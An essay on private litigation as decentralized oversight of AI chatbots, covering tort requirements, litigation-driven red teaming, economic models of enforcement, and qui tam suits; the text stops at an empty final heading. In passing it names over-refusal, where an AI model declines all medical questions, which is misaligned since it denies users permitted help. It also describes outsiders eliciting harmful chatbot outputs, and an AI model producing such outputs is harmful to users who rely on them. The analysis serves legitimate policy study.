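# Private lawsuits as a decentralized check on AI systems

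## Private lawsuits as a way of finding faults in AI systems

Private enforcement means that private parties enforce a law through lawsuits, instead of or alongside a government agency. In the United States, private parties do much of the enforcement of antitrust, securities and civil rights law, and people have begun to bring such lawsuits against companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes tort liability, the law that makes one party pay for wrongfully harming another, as America's default mechanism for governing the most advanced AI development. A regulator can review a product before its release and write safety rules for all sellers, whereas injured people sue after the harm and enforce the law "in a decentralized manner", as an article in Lawfare puts it.

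Plaintiffs and their lawyers choose for themselves where to look for faults in AI systems. They look wherever a claim might succeed, and may find a fault that the developer missed or chose not to fix. How well this works as a check on AI systems depends first on what a lawsuit requires of the plaintiff.

### What a lawsuit over an AI output requires

A civil lawsuit starts from a claim that the defendant broke a legal rule whose breach entitles the injured person to sue. Some of these rules come from judges' past decisions, such as the duty to take reasonable care, whose breach is negligence. Others come from statutes, but individuals can generally sue over a breach of a statute only if it gives them that right, called a private right of action. These rules fit AI unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices and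 that the developer, the application builder, the deploying company and the user may share responsibility.

The plaintiff also needs standing, meaning an injury that a court can recognise. Someone who reads a dangerous answer but sees that it is wrong and doesn't act on it has usually suffered no such injury.

Many AI cases stop for lack of evidence. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a Catch-22 in which a plaintiff must justify a request for the company's records using facts contained in those records. The developer may also have updated or retired the model before anyone could examine it. Some claims can succeed with less evidence. Law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court can infer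 fault from the event alone.

There must also be a defendant who can pay. An AI system has no money and nobody can sue it, so the real target is a company with assets, as Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* Individuals who share an open-source model may be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court might award. The last element is the remedy, which can be damages or an injunction. Damages are money, and they leave the company free to decide what to change. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it.

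Few individuals can afford to pay a lawyer by the hour to fight a technology company. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the recovery, and nothing if the case is lost. The law firm Wisner Baum offers these terms to people with injury claims over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Statutory damages are a sum fixed by law for each violation, and plaintiffs don't have to prove their actual loss to receive them. They add up quickly when there are many violations. Edelson PC, a plaintiffs' law firm, reports that a copyright class action against the AI developer Anthropic sought billions of dollars in statutory damages. Fee shifting makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees.

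During the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant evidence, which can reveal a company's internal test results and messages. Cen and colleagues found that when courts compelled disclosure and clear flaws came out, the parties frequently settled. A settlement is an agreement to end the case, usually for money and often on confidential terms.

### The private attorney general

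American lawyers use the term "private attorney general" for a person whom such rules encourage to sue. Judge Jerome Frank (1943) introduced it in *Associated Industries v. Ickes*, a dispute over whether businesses that bought coal could challenge government orders raising its minimum price. Government lawyers argued that only an official consumers' counsel could do so. Frank reasoned that Congress may empower any person to sue on the public's behalf.

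In *Newman v. Piggie Park Enterprises* (1968), a suit against a segregated restaurant business in South Carolina, the U.S. Supreme Court linked the label "private attorney general" to the recovery of legal fees. The part of the Civil Rights Act at issue let plaintiffs win an injunction but no damages. The justices reasoned that few people would sue if they had to pay their own lawyers, so a winning plaintiff should ordinarily recover the fees. In 1975 Justice Byron White wrote for the Court that only Congress, not judges, can make such exceptions to the American rule that each side pays its own lawyers.

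Scholars have been wary of the phrase "private attorney general". Coffee (1983), in *Rescuing the Private Attorney General*, complained that it had become "both a cliche and a crutch", and Rubenstein (2004), in *On What a "Private Attorney General" Is*, found it applied to almost anyone who mixes public and private roles in court. In August 2026 Ryan Clarkson, a lawyer whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that with Washington in gridlock, firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general". The phrase fits them only loosely, because the Newman plaintiffs could not win damages, whereas a lawyer on a contingency fee takes a share of them and so is closer to the "bounty hunter" in the subtitle of Coffee's article.

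### Red teaming without a team

Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. The US military was using the term by the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security specialists later adopted it for simulated attacks on an organisation's systems. Red teaming a chatbot usually means writing prompts until it produces something harmful, so that the developer can train or filter the behaviour away. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six such exercises and found no agreement on what to test, who should do it or how much to publish.

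Private lawsuits can extend red teaming beyond the developer's staff. If the rules on fees and damages make a harmful output worth money to whoever documents it, many people will look for one without being told to. They need no budget from the developer, and they will try things its staff would not think of. A tester is a person who seeks out a possible violation to document it rather than to use the service, and an elicited output is what the tester obtains by prompting.

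Unlike a security red team, such testers do not have permission to test the system. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), AI companies' usage policies generally prohibit prompts that elicit undesirable outputs, and a company can respond to a violation by closing the account or suing.

At least one law firm already works roughly along these lines. Edelson PC's *Artificial Intelligence*, a promotional page, describes an in-house laboratory that systematically tests chatbot safety protocols and reverse-engineers AI systems. The firm's founder, Jay Edelson, says in Lawdragon's *The Attorney Who's Been Ahead of Big Tech for Decades* (2026) that its engineers and lawyers are "pitching cases all the time". But he also says that the firm's suit against OpenAI over the suicide of a 16-year-old came to it from outside. The firm's technical investigation in that case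 came after the death.

Nobody appears to have explicitly proposed litigation as a form of red teaming. The idea combines separate literatures, one on the incentives to sue and one on testing AI systems. Henderson and colleagues come closest to joining the two when they ask whether the outputs that red teams collect expose developers to liability. They treat liability as a reason for developers to test. Litigation as red teaming requires a further step, that liability might also give outsiders a reason to test. *Legal Assistance for Victims of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a charity that would help victims sue, but the charity's purpose is to slow AI development by making investment less attractive. The law firm DLA Piper uses "legal red teaming" to mean testing on behalf of a company that deploys AI rather than suing one, and York University's *Fit for Deployment?*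 argues for adding lawyers to red teams.

### When a red-team finding can support a claim

Many outputs that would interest a red team would not support a lawsuit. Henderson and colleagues matched common red-team scenarios with the laws that might apply to them. A false accusation against a named person could be defamation, detailed instructions for killing someone could support a wrongful death claim, and a false assurance that a product is safe could be negligent misrepresentation. But hate speech and plans for world domination, which red teams often try to elicit, may give nobody a claim.

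How someone obtained the output also matters. Defamation requires publication, meaning communication of the falsehood to a third party, so people who search for themselves and read a libel have no claim on that basis. Henderson and colleagues compare prompts about an imaginary Brian Lee. If a user asks what the chatbot can tell them about Lee and it answers that he committed a robbery, it has made a false factual assertion. If the user asks for a story about a robbery by a person of that name, the result is fiction, and the user knows it. A request for "factual support" for the argument that Lee committed a robbery falls between the two. An elaborate jailbreak, a prompt built to defeat the system's safeguards, weakens the case further because a court may treat the person who wrote it as the cause of the harm. A plaintiff can still argue that the developer was negligent in failing to take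 reasonable precautions against such manipulation.

Proving state of mind is the larger obstacle. For many speech-related claims, courts have tended to require that the company knew of the particular falsehood, so knowing that its chatbot made things up in general may not be enough. A company is in a weaker position if it knows its software keeps repeating one false statement and does nothing. Sending a documented output to the developer can therefore have legal value, because it gives the developer that knowledge. The same rule gives developers a reason not to look for false outputs. For defamation by AI, Henderson and colleagues would replace it with an objective test of whether the developer used standard practices to reduce the risk.

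Their article largely set product liability aside, but plaintiffs have since turned to it. *AI Product Liability* (2026), a briefing by the law firm K&L Gates, reports that cases are converging on claims of defective design, inadequate warnings and foreseeable misuse. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve such cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review. A record of repeated failures is more useful in a claim about design than in a claim about one sentence, but design claims are still not easy to win. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable (liable without fault) if they see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

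### An invented case, from prompt to product change

Suppose a paralegal at an injury law firm suspects a popular chatbot of giving unsafe advice about medicines. She asks it 200 times, in an ordinary customer's words, whether someone on the blood thinner warfarin can take ibuprofen, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. Nine of the answers are yes. She saves each conversation with the date and the model version. The firm would not have started the search if it had expected too small a fee, and the company could have ended it early by closing her account.

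Her nine answers show that the failure can happen. They do not establish the ordinary-use rate, which is how often an output occurs when users are not testing the system. If one conversation in 10,000 raises this question and 4.5% of the answers are wrong, the rate is 4.5 per million conversations, or 450 a day at 100 million conversations a day. If real patients word the question differently and get correct answers, the number could be close to zero, and the company will argue that it is.

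The paralegal took no pills and was not injured, so the firm advertises for clients and finds a man who spent a week in hospital after following a similar answer from the chatbot. If the people harmed had never connected their injuries with the chatbot, the firm might have found no plaintiff, and the evidence would have stayed in its files. A hired red team would at least have reported the fault to the developer.

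The firm files a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, alleging negligence and a defective design. The company points to the warning under its chat box and disputes which court should hear the case. Lawfare has reported that early disputes over which court should hear a case have delayed some of the real copyright suits against AI companies.

In discovery the firm asks for chat logs and safety tests, and the company objects that the logs are private and the tests are trade secrets. The objection might well succeed. Cen and colleagues found that courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of 24 proceedings with a dispute over the source code of TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence. Yet access can expose faults that no outside test would. After a court in a criminal case ordered disclosure of the code of a similar program, FST, an audit found that it left out some weakly informative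 parts of the DNA. This omission, which the program's documentation did not mention, turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

Here the judge orders partial disclosure, and the records show that the company's staff had noticed the warfarin error four months before the patient fell ill. The company pays him a secret sum to settle, but competitors whose chatbots make the same mistake learn nothing from the case.

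The company now decides how to respond. Its engineers can correct the answer and check other drug combinations. They can also make the chatbot decline every question about medicines, which would be over-refusal, where an AI system refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. The company can also lengthen the warning or tell staff to put less in writing. Any of these may lower the risk of losing a second lawsuit, but only the correction clearly helps patients.

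### Coverage, evidence and the effect on developers

Coverage is the share of harmful behaviours, weighted by seriousness, that a method of oversight finds. If behaviour *i* has seriousness *wᵢ*, coverage is the sum of *wᵢ* over the behaviours found, divided by the sum over all that exist. A method that finds ninety trivial faults but misses one disastrous one can therefore score badly. Nobody has the full list of harmful behaviours, so coverage is more useful for comparing methods than for grading them. Feffer and colleagues found that crowdsourced testers with little time concentrated on areas where harmful outputs were easy to produce, which could leave more complex risks completely untested. Lawyers select cases by other criteria. Edelson told Lawdragon that he asks whether a 70-year-old uncle would care about the harm, and that a firm should not bring a case unless it is very confident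 of winning before a jury.

The quality of a documented output as evidence depends on whether other people can reproduce it, whether ordinary users encounter it, and how much the tester's own prompting caused it. Financial rewards for documenting faults also give testers a reason to exaggerate them. When weak claims are cheap to bring and expensive to fight, the result can be over-enforcement, in which enforcement costs more than the harm it prevents.

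The effect on developers is the hardest of the three to observe from outside, because it can be unclear whether a company has become safer or only harder to sue. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), a summary by Henderson, warns that US law may reward a hands-off approach to safety, because the more a developer shapes what its model produces, the weaker its claim to the immunity that websites have for other people's content. Defamation suits could also distort products. Henderson and colleagues expect that a developer unable to predict what its system will produce about a person might build one that produces only praise, or nothing about people at all, and so conceals true information, for example about a sexual predator.

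## When it pays to look for a violation and sue

A law firm that tests a chatbot for faults has to spend money before it knows whether the tests will produce a case. Economists treat this as a gamble and ask when a self-interested person would take it. The answer affects which faults firms test for, because a self-interested person counts a fault's potential harm to the public only to the extent that somebody will pay for it.

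### The searcher's calculation

Let *p* be the chance that a search finds a violation and *K* the cost of the search. If the firm finds one, it can sue at a cost of *L*. The defendant then pays an amount *V* with chance *q*, by judgment or settlement, and the firm keeps a share *s*. The firm pays *L* only after a find, so the search is worth its cost when

*p* × (*q* × *s* × *V* − *L*) > *K*.

The expected payment, *p* × *q* × *s* × *V*, must exceed the expected cost of searching and suing, *K* + *p* × *L*.

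Suppose a law firm would keep a third of a $300,000 claim, or $100,000, and has a 40% chance of being paid. Suing costs $25,000, and $1,000 of testing has a one-in-ten chance of finding the violation. If the firm finds it, the suit is worth $40,000 − $25,000 = $15,000 on average. A one-in-ten chance of that is worth $1,500, which is more than the tests cost, so the firm runs them. If a court decision then cuts the chance of payment to 30%, a suit is still worth $5,000 to a firm that already has the evidence. But a new search is worth only $500, which is less than the tests cost, so the firm won't start one. Legal uncertainty can therefore stop firms from searching for new violations before it stops them from suing over known ones.

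Statutory damages multiply *V* by the number of violations. They also raise *q* and lower *L*, because the plaintiff need not prove a loss. A class action, one suit on behalf of many people with the same complaint, mainly raises *V*. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $50, but 100,000 such losses make a $5 million claim, and proving what the company did costs about the same as it would for one person.

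A contingency fee sets *s*, the lawyer's share of the recovery. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, notes that a lawyer on such a fee bears the whole cost of the case but receives only part of the gain. If a case has an expected recovery of $60,000 and costs $30,000 to bring, client and lawyer together would profit from it, but a lawyer who gets a third expects only $20,000 and turns it down. Lawyers who charge by the hour have the opposite bias, toward bringing too many cases, because they are paid whatever the result, but few injured people can afford them.

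Fee shifting encourages strong claims. In one of Shavell's examples, a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $100,000 and each side would spend $80,000. If each side pays its own lawyers, the plaintiff would spend $80,000 for an expected $70,000, and so does not sue. If the loser pays for both, the plaintiff's expected legal cost falls to 30% of $160,000, or $48,000, and the plaintiff sues. The same rule discourages weak claims, because a plaintiff who will probably lose will probably pay both sides' costs. Under a one-way rule like the one in *Newman*, a losing plaintiff ordinarily does not owe the defendant's fees, so the risk of paying them does not discourage weak claims.

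*q* can be high even when the claim is unsound. Shavell describes a groundless suit that costs 10 to file. The plaintiff wins 100 if the defendant does nothing, but the defendant can defeat the claim by spending 30. Settling for 25 is cheaper for the defendant than fighting, so the plaintiff makes a profit of 15 despite having a claim that would lose at trial. This works only where suing is cheap and defending is expensive. A company will also pay more to settle if it expects a defeat to bring more suits, as a developer might reasonably fear when its model gives similar answers to millions of people. Shavell notes that the same fear can instead lead a company to fight, to look tough.

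### Paying whoever catches the offender

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed leaving much more law enforcement to people who weigh whether it pays to look for a violation and sue. As Landes and Posner (1974) describe the plan in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, private people and firms would investigate offences, catch the offenders and take them to court, even for crimes. The first to succeed would keep the entire fine, and anyone who failed would pay the defendant's legal costs.

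According to *Corruption and Private Law Enforcement* (Garoupa and Klerman, 2010), the main argument for the plan was that it would remove the incentive for bribery. A salaried inspector gains nothing from a $10,000 fine, so a $4,000 bribe leaves both the inspector and the offender better off. An enforcer who will keep the $10,000 has no reason to accept less.

Landes and Posner thought the plan was less radical than it looked. England had relied on bounties and shared fines for centuries, and in their view the American antitrust class action already had the plan's essential features. But they argued that private enforcers would enforce the law too much.

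Their argument builds on Becker's earlier work on fines. If the authorities catch every offender, a $1,000 fine is enough to deter an offence that does $1,000 of harm. If they catch one offender in 100, a $100,000 fine has the same expected cost to the offender. The purpose of the higher fine is to let the authorities enforce less and save most of what they would have spent on detection.

Private enforcers treat the same fine as a prize. At $100,000 per conviction, more firms enter the business and spend more on each case, until the average cost of a conviction equals the fine. Spending more per offence raises the chance of catching each offender. Landes and Posner showed that this chance rises even when the higher fine deters so many people that total convictions fall, because enforcers still spend more on each remaining offence. A public agency could keep detection at one in 100, but competing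 firms will push it up. The result is over-enforcement, some of which remains in their model even if the legislature lowers the fine to the best level available under private enforcement.

Statutory damages have the same problem when violations become easy to find. A legislature might set damages of $1,000 for a violation that does $20 of harm because it expects only one violator in 50 to face a suit. If software then lets law firms check every chatbot on the market overnight, nearly every violator faces a suit and pays 50 times the harm it caused.

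Part of the excess comes from the race to be first. Landes and Posner compare unclaimed offences to an open fishing ground, which anyone may exploit. Garoupa and Klerman explain that each of *n* enforcers keeps the whole gain from its own extra effort but bears only about 1/*n* of the loss when that effort deters offences and leaves fewer to catch. Giving each victim the sole right to sue ends the race over any one offence, and most AI injury claims do belong to the injured person. But nobody has the sole right to look for the underlying fault, so ten firms can test the same chatbot for the same error and then advertise for different clients.

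Landes and Posner also considered how an enforcer might increase the supply of offences by inventing one, accusing an innocent person, luring someone into an offence, or watching an attempt without stopping it because the completed crime pays better. They expected false accusations usually to be a poor investment, because the side telling the truth gets more from each dollar it spends on evidence, and they saw no good reason to expect more abuse from private enforcers than from public ones. The temptation to wait for the completed offence seems the most relevant to AI. A firm that finds a dangerous answer before anyone has relied on it earns nothing by warning the developer, but may earn a large fee once there is a victim. The firm's main risk in waiting is that a rival will reach the victim first.

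### When private enforcers do too little

Polinsky (1979), in *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, found the opposite error, too little enforcement, where harm is large. Private enforcers stay in business only if the fines they collect cover their costs. When a violation is very harmful, society may want to deter almost everyone from committing it, which takes a lot of monitoring and produces few fines. A public agency can run at a loss to do this, but a private firm will not. Raising the fine helps only until it reaches what violators own, and that limit matters for AI companies too.

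His worked example produces both errors. In round numbers, each person owns $100,000, the fine takes all of it, and the gain from breaking the rule is equally likely to be any amount up to $100,000. Catching every violator would cost $25,000 per person in the population. Competing enforcers then catch 75% of violators, a quarter of the population still breaks the rule, and their fines just cover the cost of catching them. Enforcers catch 75% whether a violation does $70,000 or $700,000 of harm, because they earn the fine and do not suffer the harm. An ideal public agency would catch 45% in the first case and raise the rate to 100% in the second, where nobody would break the rule and the agency would collect no fines.

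Polinsky showed that a government could correct the incentives of competing enforcers by paying them a bounty that differs from the fine. Under the False Claims Act, for example, people who sue over fraud on the US government receive only a share of the recovery. But if the bounty is below the fine, the offender and the enforcer can both gain by settling privately for an amount between the two. If the bounty is above the fine, enforcers gain by inventing offences or, as Garoupa and Klerman add, by paying people to commit them.

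Private deals are less of a danger when many enforcers know about the offence. Garoupa and Klerman showed that buying off one of them is then futile, because another can still prosecute. If anyone can reproduce a chatbot's output, a developer that secretly settles with one law firm is still exposed to others, and correcting the fault may be cheaper than paying repeatedly. But if the only evidence is in the company's internal records, a settlement can keep it there.

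Landes and Posner reached their over-enforcement result by comparing private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and they acknowledged that this did not show that real agencies do better. Polinsky allowed the costs of private and public enforcement to differ and found that either could be better, depending on those costs and the size of the harm.

### Private and social reasons to sue

In these models the enforcers seek fines. Shavell (1997) applied similar reasoning to ordinary plaintiffs. When deciding whether to sue, a plaintiff ignores the legal costs that the suit imposes on the defendant and the courts, which leads to too many suits. In American tort cases in 2000, plaintiffs accounted for only about 52% of the two sides' combined spending. A plaintiff also ignores the benefit to strangers when the threat of suits makes companies more careful, which can lead to too few suits.

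Shavell's later book chapters give two examples, both with an accident that happens 10% of the time and a lawsuit costing the victim $3,000 and the defendant $2,000. In the first, the victim loses $10,000 and no precaution would have helped. Victims always sue, because they can recover $10,000 by spending $3,000, but the suits prevent no accidents. In the second, the victim loses only $1,000, but a $10 precaution would cut the risk from 10% to 1%. No victim spends $3,000 to recover $1,000, so nobody takes the precaution, and the expected loss is $100 per potential accident. If victims did sue, people would take the precaution, and the expected total cost, including the precaution and legal costs, would fall to $70. The suits would be worthwhile even though each one costs the two sides five times the victim's loss.

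A suit is socially useful if the defendant could have reduced the harm at low cost, and the size of the claim is a poor guide to that. By pooling small losses, class actions can make useful suits worth bringing, but they also make suits more profitable when the defendant had no inexpensive way to reduce the harm.

Shavell suspects that product liability adds little to safety relative to its legal costs, because companies whose products injure people already lose customers. He grants that this depends on customers learning about the risks. Chatbot users may have trouble recognizing the risks because a wrong answer can look exactly like a right one, so lawsuits may add more to safety for chatbots.

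### Many searchers and no coordination

None of this settles which faults people will look for when many of them choose independently. If *n* people search for fault *i* and each has a chance *p* of finding it, all of them miss it with chance (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At least one finds it with chance

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The number of searchers *n* depends on the payoff, not on the social harm. Each new searcher adds less than the last, because the others are more likely to have found the fault already.

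Suppose a chatbot has two faults. It stores voice recordings without the written consent that a statute requires, a minor breach that carries damages of $1,000 per user. It also gives workable advice on sabotaging a city's water supply when asked the right series of questions. Nobody has acted on the advice, so there is no victim and no claim. Suppose the first fault has a seriousness of 1 and the second has a seriousness of 99.

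With 40,000 users, the consent claim is worth up to $40 million. A law firm that finds the breach has a 25% chance of payment, would keep 25% of the recovery, and would spend $500,000 on the suit, so finding the breach is worth an expected $2 million. Each search costs $100,000 and succeeds 20% of the time. If several firms succeed, each is equally likely to lead the class action and collect the fee. Nineteen firms will search, because a twentieth would expect to get back less than the $100,000 it spent.

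The nineteen firms spend $1.9 million in total. There is a 98.6% chance that at least one of them finds the consent breach, and on average nearly four do. The nineteenth firm expects to earn about $103,700, but its search adds only about $7,200 to the group's expected earnings. The rest is money the other firms would otherwise have expected to earn. No firm looks for the water-supply fault. A tester might find it by chance while checking for the consent breach, but would earn nothing by reporting it.

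Now suppose someone could reassign nine of the firms to the water-supply fault, where each has only a 5% chance of success.

| | Firms seeking consent breach | Chance of finding it | Firms seeking water-supply fault | Chance of finding it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose for themselves | 19 | 98.6% | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| Nine firms reassigned | 10 | 89.3% | 9 | 37.0% | 37.5% |

Spending on search is the same in both rows. The payoff from finding the consent breach draws too many firms to that search and away from the water-supply fault. Raising the damages makes the duplication worse. At $2,000 per user, 44 firms would join the search for the consent breach and spend $4.4 million in total, and the chance of finding it would rise from 98.6% to just over 99.99%. Still, no firm would search for the water-supply fault.

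The assumption that the firms search independently matters more than the invented percentages, and it probably makes the firms look more effective than they would be. In *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, Nakajima (2026) describes a game in which one of sixteen boxes holds a prize and each of eight searchers gets a clue that is right 20% of the time. If all of them follow their own clues, the group finds the prize 83.2% of the time. A planner who saw every clue and sent the searchers to eight different boxes would find it only 85.9% of the time. This is a good argument for decentralised search, since independent people with different hunches lose little by having no one in charge.

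The advantage depends on the searchers keeping their hunches separate. If they pool their clues and all open the most likely box, their success rate falls to 38.3%. If they pool their clues but each chooses a box selfishly, with the prize split among those who find it, the rate is 59.9%. In a much larger version of the game, selfish searchers never open boxes that fewer than two clues point to. Plaintiffs' lawyers pool clues whenever they read the same news stories and copy each other's complaints, so nineteen firms may conduct far fewer than nineteen independent searches.

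The rule for dividing rewards also affects how widely people search. Collet and Korman (2018), in *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage*, compared such rules for searchers who cannot coordinate. If everyone who reaches a site collects its full value, they all go to the richest one. Sharing the value spreads them out somewhat, but they spread out best when a lone finder takes everything and joint finders get nothing. Korman and Rodeh (2018), in *Multi-Round Cooperative Search Games with Multiple Players*, studied repeated rounds and again found this rule the best among those that treat all searchers alike. Even so, in the worst case a large group achieves only about 63% of the best possible chance of success.

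Injury suits can come close to the first, most crowded arrangement, because each firm can sign up its own clients and collect separately over the same fault. A class action with one lead firm gives latecomers less. But no sharing rule would help with the water-supply fault, which matters most, because a searcher earns nothing from finding it. In Collet and Korman's model, a site's value is both what the searcher earns and what the group gains, so the model doesn't cover this case.

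Bug bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report security flaws, can close some of that gap. The payment depends on how critical the flaw is, and no one has to be injured first. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) models a reward that grows over time to offset the increasing difficulty of finding each new bug. Statutory damages don't increase with the difficulty of finding a violation. But bounty hunters still often report the same bugs. *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) puts duplicates at 30–40% of submissions and describes researchers rushing to new programmes for higher payouts and easier bugs.

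## Qui tam suits: private rewards under government screening

In the invented example of a chatbot with two faults, no firm looked for the dangerous one because it had no victim who could sue. Fraud on the government raises a similar problem, since the loss falls on taxpayers in general. The United States addresses it with the False Claims Act, a Civil War law that Congress strengthened in 1986. The Act lets a private person, called the relator, sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase about suing for the king as well as for oneself. Relators need no injury of their own. The Supreme Court held in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000) that they have standing because the Act assigns them part of the government's claim.

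Some relators search for fraud as a business, and the Department of Justice can examine each suit before the defendant has to answer it. Four decades of these suits therefore give some evidence on whether a government office can keep the useful part of private enforcement and discard the rest.

### From a sealed complaint to a payment

A relator cannot sue without a lawyer, so lawyers are the first to screen cases. Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud*, models the relator and the lawyer as making the searcher's calculation together. Small frauds and frauds that the relator suspects but cannot document drop out at this stage. The complaint must then satisfy Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules, which requires anyone who alleges fraud to state the circumstances in detail.

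The relator files the complaint under seal, which keeps it from the public, and serves it only on the government. In an opinion for the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, Judge Don Willett (2026) explains that the seal lasts 60 days, or longer for good cause, so that the government can investigate and decide whether to take part.

The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* describes two rules against suits that add little to what is already known. The first-to-file bar blocks copies of an earlier suit, and the public-disclosure bar blocks suits based on publicly disclosed information. If the consent breach that the nineteen firms all searched for had been a false claim, only the first firm to file could have sued over it. The first-to-file bar makes it less attractive to search for what many others are seeking, but it also rewards filing early, perhaps before the evidence is good.

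The public-disclosure bar applies when substantially the same allegations have appeared in certain official proceedings or reports, or in the news media. King & Spalding's *DOJ Announces New Initiative to Prioritize Working with Certain "Data Miner" Relators* (2026) explains the exception for an "original source", a relator whose independent knowledge materially adds to the public information and who shared that knowledge with the government before filing. The government can also prevent the bar from applying. Marcus's *The Unconventional Relator* cites a pandemic-loan case in which the government did so and won a judgment of about $361,000.

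After investigating, the government has three options. It can take over the case (intervene), and the relator then receives 15–25% of any recovery. It can decline, and the relator may continue alone for 25–30%. Or it can ask the court to dismiss the suit over the relator's objection. The government has recently pursued about 22% of qui tam suits, according to the Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*. Most relators must therefore decide whether to pay to continue a case that government lawyers have reviewed and declined to take over.

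The case before Willett shows how dismissal works. Brook Jackson spent about two weeks in 2020 at Ventavia, a company that ran three sites in Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. She complained to her supervisors about breaches of the trial's rules, then reported them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Ventavia fired her the same day. Her suit alleged that Pfizer gave the FDA fabricated or manipulated data, and that the government would not have authorised and bought the vaccine without that data. The government declined to join the suit and let her continue, but later asked the court to dismiss it. It argued that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with discovery. The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal in November 2026.

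Only the first of those three reasons concerns whether the accusation was sound. The government can dismiss weak suits, but it can also dismiss a sound one that embarrasses a programme officials want to protect.

A defendant who loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. Few cases reach trial, because relators often drop the weak ones and defendants settle the clear ones. Leder-Luis obtained records of 5,967 completed suits, most of them filed between 1987 and 2012. Of the 3,269 health care suits, 35.7% recovered money. The median health care suit lasted 2.6 years, and the median settlement was $1.5 million. The mean settlement was $22.7 million, because a few were very large.

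### A record year, with much of the money under appeal

Relators filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments also reached a record that year, at more than $6.8 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that total came from qui tam suits, including suits filed in earlier years. Health care accounted for over $5.7 billion of the total.

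However, a judgment can be counted in the annual total before the defendant pays it. According to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, a review by the TAF Coalition, which supports whistleblowers, $2.29 billion came from suits that the government had declined to join. A $1.6 billion judgment against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, makes up about 70% of that, and a $290 million judgment against CVS Caremark brings the share to more than 80%. Both companies have appealed. Relators received only about $330 million that year, or 6.2% of the qui tam total, partly because the relators in those two cases have received nothing so far.

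The Janssen judgment also shows how penalties per violation add up. A jury found that the company's unlawful promotion of two HIV drugs had led to nearly 160,000 false claims. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026) divides the award into $360 million of treble damages and $1.28 billion of penalties. The loss before trebling was therefore $120 million, and the penalties were about $8,000 per claim. The total award is almost 14 times the loss.

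Janssen argues that both the size of the penalties and qui tam suits themselves are unconstitutional. The Third Circuit heard the appeal on 18 March 2026 and then appointed a special mediator. The case was still pending on 12 October, when the law firm Morrison Foerster published its newsletter *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

None of these totals shows what share of fraud the suits catch, because nobody knows how much fraud there is. TAF Coalition points out that qui tam recoveries in 2025 equalled about 0.076% of federal spending. Leder-Luis cites an official estimate that $48 billion of payments in one part of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, were "improper" in 2017. But that estimate includes honest claims with missing paperwork and omits fraudulent claims that were fully documented.

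### How well the government screens

Most of the money recovered in qui tam suits comes from those the government joins, and most of the suits it declines end in dismissal. Critics of qui tam infer that declined suits are mostly worthless. Relators' supporters reply that suits succeed because the government joins them, since it can threaten to exclude a contractor from future federal business. Either explanation would produce this pattern.

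Engstrom (2013), in *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement*, examined the question with data on about 4,000 suits filed between 1986 and 2011. He mostly rejected the claims that the department's choices were partisan or unrelated to merit. But he found substantial evidence that other considerations also affected them, including a shortage of staff and the department's wish to police collusive settlements, the private deals that Polinsky's model predicts.

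The department was also less likely to join suits against Fortune 100 companies or leading defence contractors, Engstrom told Stanford Law School. He argued that findings like this cast doubt on judges who treat the government's decision not to join a suit as evidence against the claim. In one such case, the government had joined the suit against seven defendants but not against more than 400 others, and the Fifth Circuit wrote that the claims against the others "presumably lacked merit".

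The department can also learn something from who is suing. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom, 2012) examined the same period to test the complaint that professional plaintiffs were harming the system. Law firms that specialised in qui tam won more often than less experienced firms and uncovered larger frauds. Repeat relators won less often than people who sued once, but recovered substantially more when they won.

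A low success rate can therefore be a poor guide to a relator's value. A relator who wins 20% of suits and recovers $10 million per win brings in $2 million per suit filed, while one who wins 40% and recovers $3 million per win brings in $1.2 million. But for each success, the first relator also puts more defendants who are innocent or not proven liable through an investigation, a burden that the recovery figures leave out.

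### What the suits deter

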